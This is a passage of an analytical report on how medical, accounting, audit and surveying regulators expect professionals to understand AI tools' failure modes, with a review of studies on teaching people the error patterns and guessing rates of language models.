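The most detailed text on training, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, is addressed to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote it in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops standards for the field. RUAIH recommends that a hospital train clinicians and staff for their own roles and on the specific tools they use, including each tool's limitations. At a minimum, the hospital should set out in writing how users will get that training and the tool's documentation. It should decide which tools require user training before they go live and which require it regularly, and consider a general course in AI literacy for everyone.

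This puts the duty on the organisation that has the information. The same guidance tells hospitals to ask vendors about known risks, biases and limitations, and a hospital can refuse to buy a tool without those answers. But the hospital only has to document its arrangements for training, so it could comply fully without finding out whether any doctor had learned to spot an error.

The guidance is also voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* lists education and training among the certification's standards and notes that it applies to hospitals, not products.

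The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than documentation tools, which need only periodic checks. This seems too relaxed for AI scribes. If a scribe omits an important fact from one note in 100, and errors occur independently, an audit of 50 notes will contain no such omission about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Even when the audit does include one, the auditors can recognise it only if they have something to compare the note with.

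The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has so far concentrated on what AI may do. Its press release *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguished AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) reported the AMA's framework for AI agents in October. The AMA is a membership body, so neither text binds doctors the way a licensing rule does.

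Specialty bodies can exert pressure through accreditation. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners has added mandatory AI criteria to its accreditation standards for practices, according to Healthed's *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards*. The college suggests that practices audit the results of AI recommendations for missed, mistaken and excessive diagnoses, and track complaints. For a small practice, an audit may be more useful than a course because it shows how the practice's own tool fails with its own patients.

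| Text | What the doctor should understand | Who provides training | Proof of understanding | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB, 2024 | The particular tool's design, training data and outputs | Accredited courses; whoever selects the tool | None, but she must be able to justify her decisions | Guidance to state boards |
| New Mexico Medical Board, 2025 revision | AI in general, at a basic level; its limitations and biases | Not specified; courses encouraged | She should "demonstrate" it; no method given | Board policy, with disciplinary penalties |
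| GMC | Nothing specific to AI; enough to work competently | Not specified | None | Advice on binding standards |
| Ahpra | The particular tool's product information | Not specified | None | Guidance on existing codes |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | AI basics, and the particular tool's proper use and limitations | The hospital | None; the hospital documents how it trains users | Voluntary, for hospitals |

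### State laws on reviewing AI output

American legislatures have mostly written duties to check AI output. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to send patients clinical information. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains that the provider must tell the patient that AI generated the message, unless a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed it. Review is therefore optional. The wording is stricter in one respect than the state's new law for lawyers, from which legislators removed the word "read".

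Another California law, Senate Bill 1120, requires review, but by someone other than the patient's own doctor. According to the *State AI Health Tracker*, a qualified healthcare practitioner must review decisions on whether treatment is medically necessary and whether insurance covers it, so that automated systems do not decide alone. An Arkansas law that does not mention AI has a similar effect on prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of treatment in advance.

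Texas comes closest to a general duty for the treating clinician. Its Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, if they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's medical records standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. It is debatable whether the review requirement covers an AI scribe that only takes notes, since the law attaches that requirement to diagnostic use.

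None of these laws requires the reviewer to know how the tool fails. This omission matters less when she can compare the output with a source, as an insurer's reviewer can with the patient's file, but it matters a great deal for an AI scribe.

### A missing allergy

Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about a painful knee. While describing an old injury, she mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. The AI scribe drafts a note that covers her knee, the examination and the plan but leaves out the reaction to penicillin. The doctor reads the note, finds nothing wrong and signs it. A month later, another doctor checks the record for allergies, sees none and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin.

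Under the FSMB's guidance, the first doctor should have known that an AI-generated record can be inaccurate without proper oversight, and should have reviewed it to ensure that the data captured was accurate. She met the literal terms of that review requirement, because everything the scribe captured was accurate. Ahpra makes her responsible for the record's "accuracy and relevance", and every sentence in the note is accurate and relevant. A disciplinary panel would probably still find fault, because an adequate record includes a serious allergy, but neither regulator's wording would have prompted her to look for one. Ahpra would also have expected her to read the product information first, which might have warned her about omissions if the vendor had chosen to mention them.

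In New Mexico, the board could ask whether she had properly understood and overseen the scribe, and could order retraining. The GMC would have expected her to work within her competence, but leaves her to decide what that means for a scribe. Its duty to report is clearer. British doctors must report incidents involving medical devices, including software and digital tools, that put a patient at risk or could do so. If the scribe counts as a medical device, she would have to report the missing allergy even if she caught it before anyone prescribed anything.

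The Joint Commission and CHAI would have had her hospital or clinic train her on that particular scribe and its limitations. California's notice law would not have applied to the note, but it would apply if the clinic sent the patient an AI-written summary that nobody had reviewed. If the Texas condition extends to scribes, it would have required a review, and she did review the note.

Two Australian texts address her actual mistake. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns clinicians that AI scribes can omit steps in treatment plans, and warns them about automation bias. It tells them to check summaries for hallucinations, over-summarisation and missing information, ideally as soon as the consultation ends. In *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), written for doctors in New South Wales, the Health Professional Councils Authority requires a review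 for accuracy and completeness every time, and asks doctors to consider how long that will take. Both texts leave responsibility for the record with the doctor.

A doctor who followed this advice would read the note against her memory of the conversation and look for anything missing while the patient was still there to correct her. If the scribe kept a transcript, she could search it for "allergic", but she would miss a patient who said only that her face swelled up. It would be more reliable to ask every patient directly about allergies and type the answer into the record herself.

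## What accountants, auditors and surveyors are asked to know

Accountants, auditors and surveyors can usually check an AI tool's output because they mostly work from records such as invoices, leases and photographs. An auditor who has a tool summarise a company's board minutes, for example, can open the minutes and see what the summary left out. But a tool that reads 1,000 contracts saves no time if a person then reads them all, so somebody has to decide when checking a sample of the output, or testing the tool beforehand, is enough. In these professions, the firm often makes that decision and has much of the responsibility for knowing how the tool fails.

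### The international ethics code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics on which accountancy bodies in many countries base their own. It leaves discipline to the bodies that adopt the code. In April 2023, it issued revisions on technology (IESBA, 2023). The general provisions took effect on 15 December 2024, and those on auditors' independence apply to audits of periods that began on or after that date.

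Under the revised code, staying competent includes keeping up with "technology-related developments" as well as technical, professional and business ones. This is close to Comment 8 in the American lawyers' rules and has the same weakness, which is that an accountant can follow AI news closely and learn nothing about the product she uses.

The passage on relying on a technology's output is more useful. An accountant who intends to use such output must determine whether the use is "appropriate for the intended purpose", whether the technology is an old spreadsheet macro or a chatbot. The factors she should consider include how far she will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for this purpose, whether the inputs are suitable, and whether she, or an expert she can consult, is able to understand, use and explain the technology. An IESBA working group had already concluded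 that accountants need not be experts if they have a reasonable understanding and access to someone who is.

The code also lists automation bias, "a tendency to favor output generated from automated systems", alongside more familiar biases that can distort an accountant's judgement, such as overconfidence. It therefore covers a weakness of the user as well as the faults of the tool, though an accountant who knows the term may still defer to the tool's output.

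An accountant might use an AI tool to sort a client's payments into tax categories. The code requires her to consider whether anyone has tried the tool on similar payments. If it files a new roof under repairs and she doubts the result, the passage on automation bias gives her a reason to take that doubt seriously. But nothing in the code would lead her to suspect that the tool confuses repairs with improvements, so if she has no doubts of her own, she has no reason to check.

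### Sorting technologies by their traits

In July 2026 IESBA (2026) announced a staff paper on emerging technologies, including AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The staff organised it by the characteristics these technologies share. Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* that they did this because the technologies develop rapidly, but the characteristics that matter for ethical risk stay fairly constant.

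*Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026), published by ICAEW, one of the UK's main accountancy bodies, lists seven characteristics of the technology. Opacity hides errors and assumptions inside a system. Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different outputs, so trying a tool once on a batch of invoices doesn't show an accountant how it will handle the same batch later. Data dependence means that the quality of the output depends on the quality of the data. Perpetual adaptivity means that a system changes its behaviour in response to feedback or new conditions, which can make earlier tests worthless. Autonomy is the ability to operate with little human oversight. Scalability and speed can spread one mistake to every client's file before anyone has checked any of them.

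These traits explain why errors are hard to find, and they help an accountant plan her checks. If she knows that a tool is non-deterministic, she will test it several times. But she could know all seven traits and still not know that her tool sometimes reads bracketed figures, which are negative in accounts, as positive. She can learn that only by testing the tool or hearing from someone who has used it.

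Under the staff paper's standard for competence, an accountant should have or obtain a "sufficient understanding of the technology" to judge whether to use it and whether to rely on its output. This is a good test because it ties the knowledge to a decision, but it is somewhat circular, since an accountant who knows too little about a tool may not realise it. The paper adds that accountants need to re-evaluate a technology over time, because a model's accuracy can decline and a supplier can change the software without being fully open about it. As a staff publication, it helps accountants apply the code but does not amend it. IESBA planned to follow it with more practical guidance, starting with AI.

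### Britain, Ireland and Australia

In June 2026, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five professional bodies in the UK and Ireland, released a draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) for consultation. The draft builds on the IESBA code. Under it, accountants must acquire the skills to use AI tools effectively and ethically, understand AI's inherent limitations, and be able to explain any material limitations of a tool or its output to the client. The last duty could have more effect than the others, because an accountant who has to explain a tool's limitations must first learn them.

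CCAB's draft sets a much stricter duty to check AI outputs than to know how the tools fail. Under the draft, accountants should never take an AI output at face value and should always verify it against authoritative sources. It makes no exception for tools that an accountant has tested. Its list of common risks includes hallucinations, bias and opacity, but not omissions. As with the lawyer's brief, checking every statement in an AI-drafted tax memo might not reveal a relief that the tool failed to mention.

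CCAB wants accountants to set limits on what an AI agent may do, monitor it, and make sure they can intervene if it exceeds those limits. It mentions "kill switches" as one possible safeguard. It also warns that an agent making decisions for an audit client could put the auditor in the position of managing the company she is supposed to audit.

CCAB's ethics group produced the draft by giving several AI tools an initial draft, an earlier CCAB statement as a template and links to reference material, then combining and editing the results. Technical specialists from each of the five bodies reviewed the text before publication. The published version still refers to limitations on "the use of the took" and expresses the hope that agents will not "beach the principles" of professional behaviour. Language models seldom make such slips, so a person may well have introduced them during editing. They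 are harmless, but they show how easily a plausible mistake can get past several qualified readers. A spellchecker would accept "took" and "beach" because they are real words, and a wrong figure in a set of accounts can similarly look like any other figure.

In 2025, a consultancy in Australia partly refunded the government over AI errors in a report. The country's Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents and can suspend them or end their registration, also chose to interpret existing duties. In July 2026 it published final guidance on how its Code of Professional Conduct applies to the use of AI (Taylor, 2026, *TPB publishes finalised guidance on AI for tax practitioners*). The code already required practitioners to maintain their knowledge and skills and to take reasonable care to apply the tax laws correctly. A tax agent who copies last year's threshold from a chatbot could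 breach the code even if she didn't know that chatbots can be out of date.

### What auditors need from their firms

To give an opinion on a company's accounts, an auditor has to gather evidence and judge how far it can support her conclusion. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative AI and agents in March 2026. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called it the first from any audit regulator in the world.

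The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that build an audit firm's tools and methods. An ordinary auditor may never read it and would depend on her firm to pass on what matters. It sorts the faults in a language model's output into five kinds: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. A distortion misrepresents the meaning or emphasis of real information, a category that would cover many misgrounded citations. The list is one of the most practical in any of the four professions because a reviewer can check a document for each fault in turn.

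The FRC also explains how these faults arise in agents. In many agents, one language model acts as an orchestrator, which interprets the goal, plans the work and combines the results. The orchestrator may leave out part of the goal at the start, or attribute an invented conclusion to another component. On a long task, it may repeatedly compress its instructions to save space until their meaning has changed, and then work competently towards the wrong goal. Faults can also arise when each component works as intended, for example if information loses a little meaning each time it passes from one component to the next. Knowing how each component fails may therefore not be enough to predict how the whole system will fail.

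Even a correct output can mislead. In an example from the FRC, a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor mistakes the result for a complete summary of the contracts and does not look for other obligations that the accounts should reflect. Because the output was correct, no measure of over-reliance would count her mistake. To avoid it, she needs to know what the tool was set to find, which is easier to teach than an error rate.

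Much of this knowledge can come from certification, in which a firm tests a tool for a particular use before releasing it to staff. The FRC suggests testing typical cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses such as overconfidence, then telling staff about any problems found. Reviewers should know the main risks for the particular tool and use. Through testing, a large audit firm can learn things that a sole practitioner in law has to ask a vendor about. The FRC also treats education as ongoing, since an update or a new use may introduce new faults.

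Firms have considerable discretion over how to combine these measures. The FRC accepts that staff may review a tool's output less extensively if the tool performs well in testing and they have had suitable training. This is sensible only if the training works. Auditors who take a course on automation bias but remain as susceptible as before will check less and catch fewer errors than if they had not been trained.

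The auditor's knowledge plays very different roles in two of the guidance's worked examples. In one, a tool summarises board minutes so that the auditor can concentrate on the parts most relevant to risk. The firm trains her on the faults it found in testing, and she must still read the minutes herself. Knowing those faults can help her notice an omission in the summary, which she can check against the minutes.

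In the other example, a tool selects contracts for the auditor to test. A language model extracts terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates those that need judgement. The system then scores each contract, and the auditor tests every one above a threshold. Nobody reviews the classifications one by one, although the auditor has to consider whether the overall result fits her understanding of the company. If 40 of 1,000 contracts are risky and the tool finds nine in ten of them, four risky contracts will go untested. The firm tells her to watch for signs that the tool has misjudged the untested contracts. She may see such signs if the same kind of error affects the contracts she tests, but her knowledge of the tool is little help in finding errors in the others. The client's protection comes mostly from the firm's testing and its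 choice of threshold.

Firms may not have been learning enough from their tools. *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), a June 2025 review by the regulator, the FRC, examined how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools. caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that none of the six formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The review covered automated tools in general, and firms may have improved since. But a firm can test a tool thoroughly before release and still not know whether its auditors catch the remaining errors.

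Smaller firms may have less to pass on. The law firm DAC Beachcroft observes that much of the audit market is waiting before committing significant resources to AI. It also lists staff who don't understand a tool's limits as a liability risk for audit firms.

An auditor who never uses AI may still need to understand it, because the company she audits may use it to prepare the accounts. In October 2026 the AICPA, the main US accountancy body, issued guidance that covers both auditors' own use of AI and their clients' use of it (Umesh (2026), *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). Knowing how a tool fails would not help an auditor with a different problem, which can arise even when the tool works well. In November the FRC warned auditors that sharing insights from their technology with a client's management can compromise their independence, especially if the work behind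 an insight was not part of the audit (Umesh (2026), *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

### The surveyors' standard

Surveyors have the clearest duty to know how AI fails. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a membership body whose standards apply worldwide, unless local law conflicts with them. Its standard on AI, Pullinger and Rowlands's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026. Its glossary defines a failure mode as "a particular way in which an AI system might fail to perform its function".

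A member who uses AI to deliver surveying services must have a basic understanding of four things:

- what kinds of AI system exist, roughly how each kind works, and where it falls short or fails
- the chance that an output is wrong
- the bias that any such system may carry
- how AI systems use data, and the risks this creates

RICS uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, and this is a "must". It concedes that members' present knowledge is uneven.

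The standard applies to output that has a material impact on a surveying service. RICS gives the example of a document summary that a surveyor relies on in a report. If a surveyor valuing a flat relies on an AI summary of the lease in her report, she has to record that use of AI and why it is material. If she decides that it is not material, she does not have to record anything, so an investigator would have no record of the decision if it was mistaken.

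Her firm must also assess in writing, before using the tool, whether AI is the most appropriate means of doing the job. Before buying the tool, it must put written questions to the supplier. It must keep a register of the AI systems it uses, with the next review date for each, and a separate risk register that describes each risk, its likelihood and impact, and the plan for managing it. The people who make decisions about AI must update the risk register at least quarterly.

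The firm's policies must also set out training, at least yearly, for everyone who buys or uses AI. A separate rule requires yearly training on privacy risks for staff with access to confidential data. Both rules apply to firms that RICS regulates, so a surveyor who works elsewhere must still know the four things, but the standard doesn't require her employer to teach her.

RICS requires the surveyor to use her professional judgement to decide whether the summary is reliable, and to document the decision. She must write down her assumptions, each main concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and whether the summary is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the summary.

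This written decision is the best part of the standard because it can prompt a surveyor who knows how a tool fails to check for that failure. Suppose the summary leaves out a clause that doubles the ground rent every ten years, which could greatly reduce the flat's value. A surveyor who knows that these tools omit things might write that the summary may be missing unusual terms. She must then state whether she could lessen that concern, and the obvious way is to read the rent clauses herself. A surveyor without that knowledge can complete the form by writing that AI sometimes makes mistakes but the summary seems clear and consistent, and still miss the clause. Even the first surveyor only has to state whether she could lessen the concern, although her general duty of competence would make it hard to justify not doing so.

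The standard also makes accepting an output slightly easier than rejecting it. A surveyor who finds an output unfit for its purpose must tell the client so in writing, with her reasons. If she finds it reliable, she only has to keep her decision on file and share it if asked. A tired surveyor may therefore approve a doubtful summary to avoid writing to the client, though most would not approve a bad one.

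For automated or high-volume output, RICS generally does not expect a written decision on every item. Members and firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals. RICS doesn't specify the interval or the sample size, though a smaller sample is more likely to miss rare errors. It also doesn't define high volume. A surveyor who values ten flats a week and spends ten minutes on each written decision will spend about 77 hours a year on them, assuming 46 working weeks, so she has a good reason to argue that her output is high-volume.

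### No syllabus and no test

RICS requires surveyors to have a basic understanding of how different types of AI fail, but it does not list the failure modes they must understand. A surveyor could therefore meet the duty with general knowledge of language models and know nothing about the tool that summarised a lease for her. Her firm must be able to explain that tool's limitations to a client who asks, but the standard doesn't explicitly require the firm to teach them to her.

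The standard requires no exam and does not specify how long the training should last or what it should cover. A firm could comply by having its surveyors look for errors in real lease summaries, or by showing them a video about chatbots once a year. RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases and expects that courts probably will too. An investigator could easily establish that a firm had no risk register, but it would be much harder to establish that a surveyor lacked a basic understanding of failure modes when she accepted a lease summary, unless her written decision showed it.

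The standard also has no separate provisions on agents. The reliability decision suits a summary or a valuation, which a surveyor can examine before anyone relies on it, but not an agent that has already emailed a tenant to arrange an inspection. A firm's policies must cover how human judgement interacts with AI systems, so a careful firm would require approval for such actions, but RICS leaves that to the firm. CCAB and the FRC, writing six to nine months later, both addressed agents explicitly.

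### General codes and itemised standards

The case for a general code is that it lasts. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* argues that IESBA's principles need no rewriting each time a new tool appears. For example, the requirement to decide whether a use of technology is appropriate applied to AI agents before most accountants had used one. But such a code gives accountants little they can act on, and two conscientious people might read it and do entirely different things.

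An itemised standard makes it much clearer what a firm must do and whether it has done it, but it also creates paperwork. A regulated firm that uses AI under the RICS standard needs two registers, a set of policies, a written assessment of each use, records of its inquiries to suppliers, terms for clients and the reliability decisions. A large firm can assign this to a compliance department, but in a two-person practice the surveyors do it themselves, which leaves them less time to inspect buildings and read leases. Long guidance also takes time to read. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) advises auditors to start with the worked examples, because the document "needs time to digest".

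RICS itemises the records surveyors must keep but describes what they must know only in general terms. Its clause on failure modes is hardly more specific than the IESBA code. The FRC explains in detail how tools fail but gives firms wide discretion over what to do about it. A surveyor who wants to know what might be wrong with a lease summary would find the FRC's guidance for auditors more useful than her own profession's standard.

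The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes global auditing standards, has tried to combine the two approaches. In December 2025 it decided to keep its binding standards and add non-binding guidance on AI, which it said would let it move more quickly and adapt as the technology changed (IAASB, 2026). *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the first of four guides, on basic concepts, appeared in November 2026, and that the one on how audit teams should use and oversee the tools is due in April or May 2027. That is at least sixteen months after the decision, which is slow given that vendors update the tools far more often.

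Still, a short binding rule combined with a separate list of failures seems right. The rule should require knowledge of the tool the professional actually uses, as the IESBA staff paper does and the RICS clause does not. The list should be in a document that the professional body can revise every few months. RICS already publishes optional practice information and could put such a list there. Members could ignore it, but they would have trouble justifying that after an error.

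The four professions differ more in how their members' knowledge would be checked than in what they want members to know. The table gives the main position in each profession and names the professional body in brackets where bodies disagree.

| | Law | Medicine | Accounting and audit | Surveying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they must know | What the tool can and cannot do; its risks | From basic AI literacy (New Mexico) to a tool's design, training data and outputs (FSMB) | Enough to judge whether to use a technology and rely on its output | Basic workings, limitations and failure modes; risks of error, bias and data use |
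| About which tool | The specific tool | The specific tool (FSMB, Ahpra) or AI in general (New Mexico) | The technology in use; for audit reviewers, the specific tool and use | Types of AI; the firm must also be able to explain the specific system |
| How they acquire it | Their own study, or advice from someone who knows | Courses, product information or hospital training, mostly voluntary | Continuing learning and access to experts; in audit, the firm's training | Training at least yearly under the firm's policy, with no set content |
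| How they prove it | No test | No test; doctors must be able to justify decisions (FSMB) | No test; audit files record the use of AI tools | No test; written decisions on reliability give some evidence |
| What follows a breach | Court sanctions, mostly for unchecked filings; professional discipline | Discipline, up to loss of the licence | Discipline by the professional body or regulator | Discipline by RICS; courts may also consider the standard |

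## Choosing which failures to teach

RICS requires surveyors to understand how AI fails but does not list the failures, so whoever writes the training has to choose which ones to teach. A legal research tool may misquote old judgments, miss unpublished ones, confuse two companies with similar names and go wrong in dozens of other ways. A lawyer reading a draft on a deadline will remember only a few of these failures.

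*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures for choosing which failure patterns to teach. A failure pattern describes the cases where a tool tends to go wrong. Both measures require someone to first mark a large set of the tool's outputs right or wrong.

### Coverage and error ratio

Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fall under a pattern:

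coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

The error ratio compares wrong and right outputs among the cases that fit:

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

An error ratio of 0.5 means the tool gives one wrong output for every two right ones, so it fails in a third of the cases that fit the pattern. A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the tool's errors, and one with a high error ratio gives few false alarms.

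Suppose a legal research tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs, and its users suspect two patterns in the errors. After the supplier updates the tool, someone checks another 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Quotations from old cases | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Complex questions | 90 | 710 | 90% | 0.13 |
| All, after the update | 20 | 980 | 100% | 0.02 |
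| Quotations from old cases, after the update | 2 | 98 | 10% | 0.02 |

Before the update, "complex questions" is the weaker lesson, even though it covers 90% of the errors. It fits 800 of the 1,000 outputs, and the tool is wrong on 11% of those, hardly more than its overall 10%. A lawyer who learns to be careful with complex questions therefore has to be careful with most outputs. Stringham and colleagues warn that very high coverage may be a sign that a pattern is too broad to act on.

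"Quotations from old cases" is worth teaching because it helps a lawyer decide which outputs to check. If she has time to check 100, she will find 40 errors if she checks only quotations from old cases, about 11 if she checks only answers to complex questions, and about 10 if she picks outputs at random.

Neither measure has a correct cut-off. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 in their analysis but note that 0.33, or one wrong output in four, might justify a warning in medical diagnosis. They suggest setting the cut-offs with the people affected or testing how well the teaching works at several cut-offs, though such testing could be very expensive.

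### How lessons expire

After the update in the example, old quotations are no riskier than anything else the tool produces. The lawyer was right to focus on them before the update, but if she still checks all 100 of them, she will find two errors, as many as she would expect in a random 100, and the other 18 errors will be elsewhere.

Stringham and colleagues found a similar decline between two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). They used 4,900 school mathematics problems that another team had sorted by required skill, such as solving a linear equation. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five kinds of problem, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such kind, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Anyone who had learned to expect failures on the original five kinds would have had to discard at least four of those lessons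 a year later.

The remaining 88.8% of GPT-4o's errors fell outside the groups that met the cut-off. Other groupings might have revealed more patterns, since the researchers sorted the problems only by school skill. They also left out one kind of problem with 0% accuracy because its error ratio would have distorted the comparison. A teacher would want to include that kind first, so the figures may understate how much there was to teach.

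The number of patterns also depended on who made the model. Three Claude models in the same analysis had between four and seven each, so a lesson about "AI and school mathematics" would have been wrong for some users even when it was new.

As a tool improves, its remaining errors also become harder to study. In the invented example, someone who wanted 100 errors to sort into patterns had to mark 1,000 outputs before the update and about 5,000 after it.

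Software can help describe the patterns, but its descriptions need checking. In their simplest method, Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what the questions had in common. They then had another model score how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The average score ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. One attempt to describe errors in abstract algebra by a different method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which is too vague to be useful.

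### Attempts to teach failure patterns

A well-chosen pattern helps only if people can apply it, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 people online to do one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some saw suggestions from a simulated AI. Others saw both the suggestions and a note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI handled badly. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% or 20% of those in the weak groups.

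Each of the three tasks had two weak groups. The notes significantly improved people's accuracy in only one of the six, a pair of similar-looking woodpeckers. People with the notes overrode the AI's mistakes on these birds, while most people who saw only its suggestions missed those mistakes.

More surprisingly, people who read in the notes that the AI was 20% accurate on hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks did no better on those reviews than people without the notes. Each review was either real or fake, so people with the notes could have reversed the AI's answer every time and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes did not make it clear enough what to do. A lesson that gives an error rate should therefore also include an instruction, such as opening the judgment and comparing the words.

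The notes had a more consistent effect on items without a warning. People relied on the AI more for these items and usually benefited, because it was nearly always right about them. This evidence is fairly weak, since the gains were statistically significant only in comparison with people who had no AI. People who saw the notes did not report trusting the AI more than the others did.

In real work, this extra reliance could be dangerous. Before the update in the invented example, 60 of the 100 errors did not involve old quotations. A lawyer who checked the old quotations but trusted the other 900 outputs would accept an error in about one of every 15. So a lesson should also state its coverage, to make clear how many errors it leaves out.

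Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people lessons before they started work. In each lesson, a person tried an example, learned whether she and the AI had been right, and then read a description of the wider group of examples it came from, with advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group. In one experiment, people had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Those who used the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who had them.

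The same approach failed with a language model. People answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, and scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Another group had no lessons, but some of their questions came with advice on when to use the model. They scored 69.8%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. The model's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people already had some warning. People also scored much lower than the model, 53% on their own against its 73%. Someone who knows that the model is weak on a question but doesn't know the answer may do best to accept its suggestion anyway. This second problem should be smaller for professionals, because a lawyer who distrusts a quotation can look it up. The experiment did not test that, because its participants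 came from a crowdsourcing website.

Stringham and colleagues measured how well people predicted the model's failures, because they thought the accuracy of the final answers was the wrong measure. They taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, using the descriptions from Mozannar's study. Before and after the lessons, each person said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, without having to answer them. Eighteen of the 20 predicted the failures better afterwards. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which researchers usually consider large.

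That result is encouraging but not very secure. The study had no control group and used the same 20 questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again. Some may also have come from the scoring. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% on questions that fitted none of the taught patterns, but people could hardly have known that none applied before they had seen the patterns. Avoiding a failure also takes more than predicting it.

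The results by subject are more useful for designing a course. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the lessons mentioned. But it fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, which the lessons did not mention. The lessons described the model as good at questions related to sociology, and people seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards.

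A professional who stretches a lesson about a tool's strengths in this way will stop checking where she most needs to. One remedy is to teach each pattern along with similar cases where it doesn't hold. For example, professionals might learn that the research tool misquotes old judgments but gives their dates correctly, or that it summarises contracts well but not the schedules attached to them. Mozannar's method for writing descriptions already does something similar, by comparing examples inside a group with ones like them outside it.

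Once somebody has confirmed a pattern of failure, there is good reason to state it outright rather than let people discover it through experience. In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues describe, people had to put the patterns into words themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

### How often different models guess

A course also has to specify which tool it is about, because models released within weeks of each other behave very differently when they lack the right answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a set of factual questions on law, health, business and other fields. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses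 when it lacks the right answer. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it did not give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

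A model that guesses less does not necessarily know more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%, while Opus was right on about 65% and wrong on 17%. Opus gave about one wrong answer for every four right ones, and Carbon one for every 13. These error rates should not be applied to ordinary work, because the firm removes questions that have become too easy. A product that searches documents before answering may also behave differently from the model alone.

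Users of these two models need different lessons. A lawyer who uses Opus should learn that its answer to an obscure question may well be a guess. Carbon leaves more questions unanswered, so a lawyer who uses it should know where else to look. The lesson may also depend on her field. Different models led in law, business and health when the firm published its first results in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

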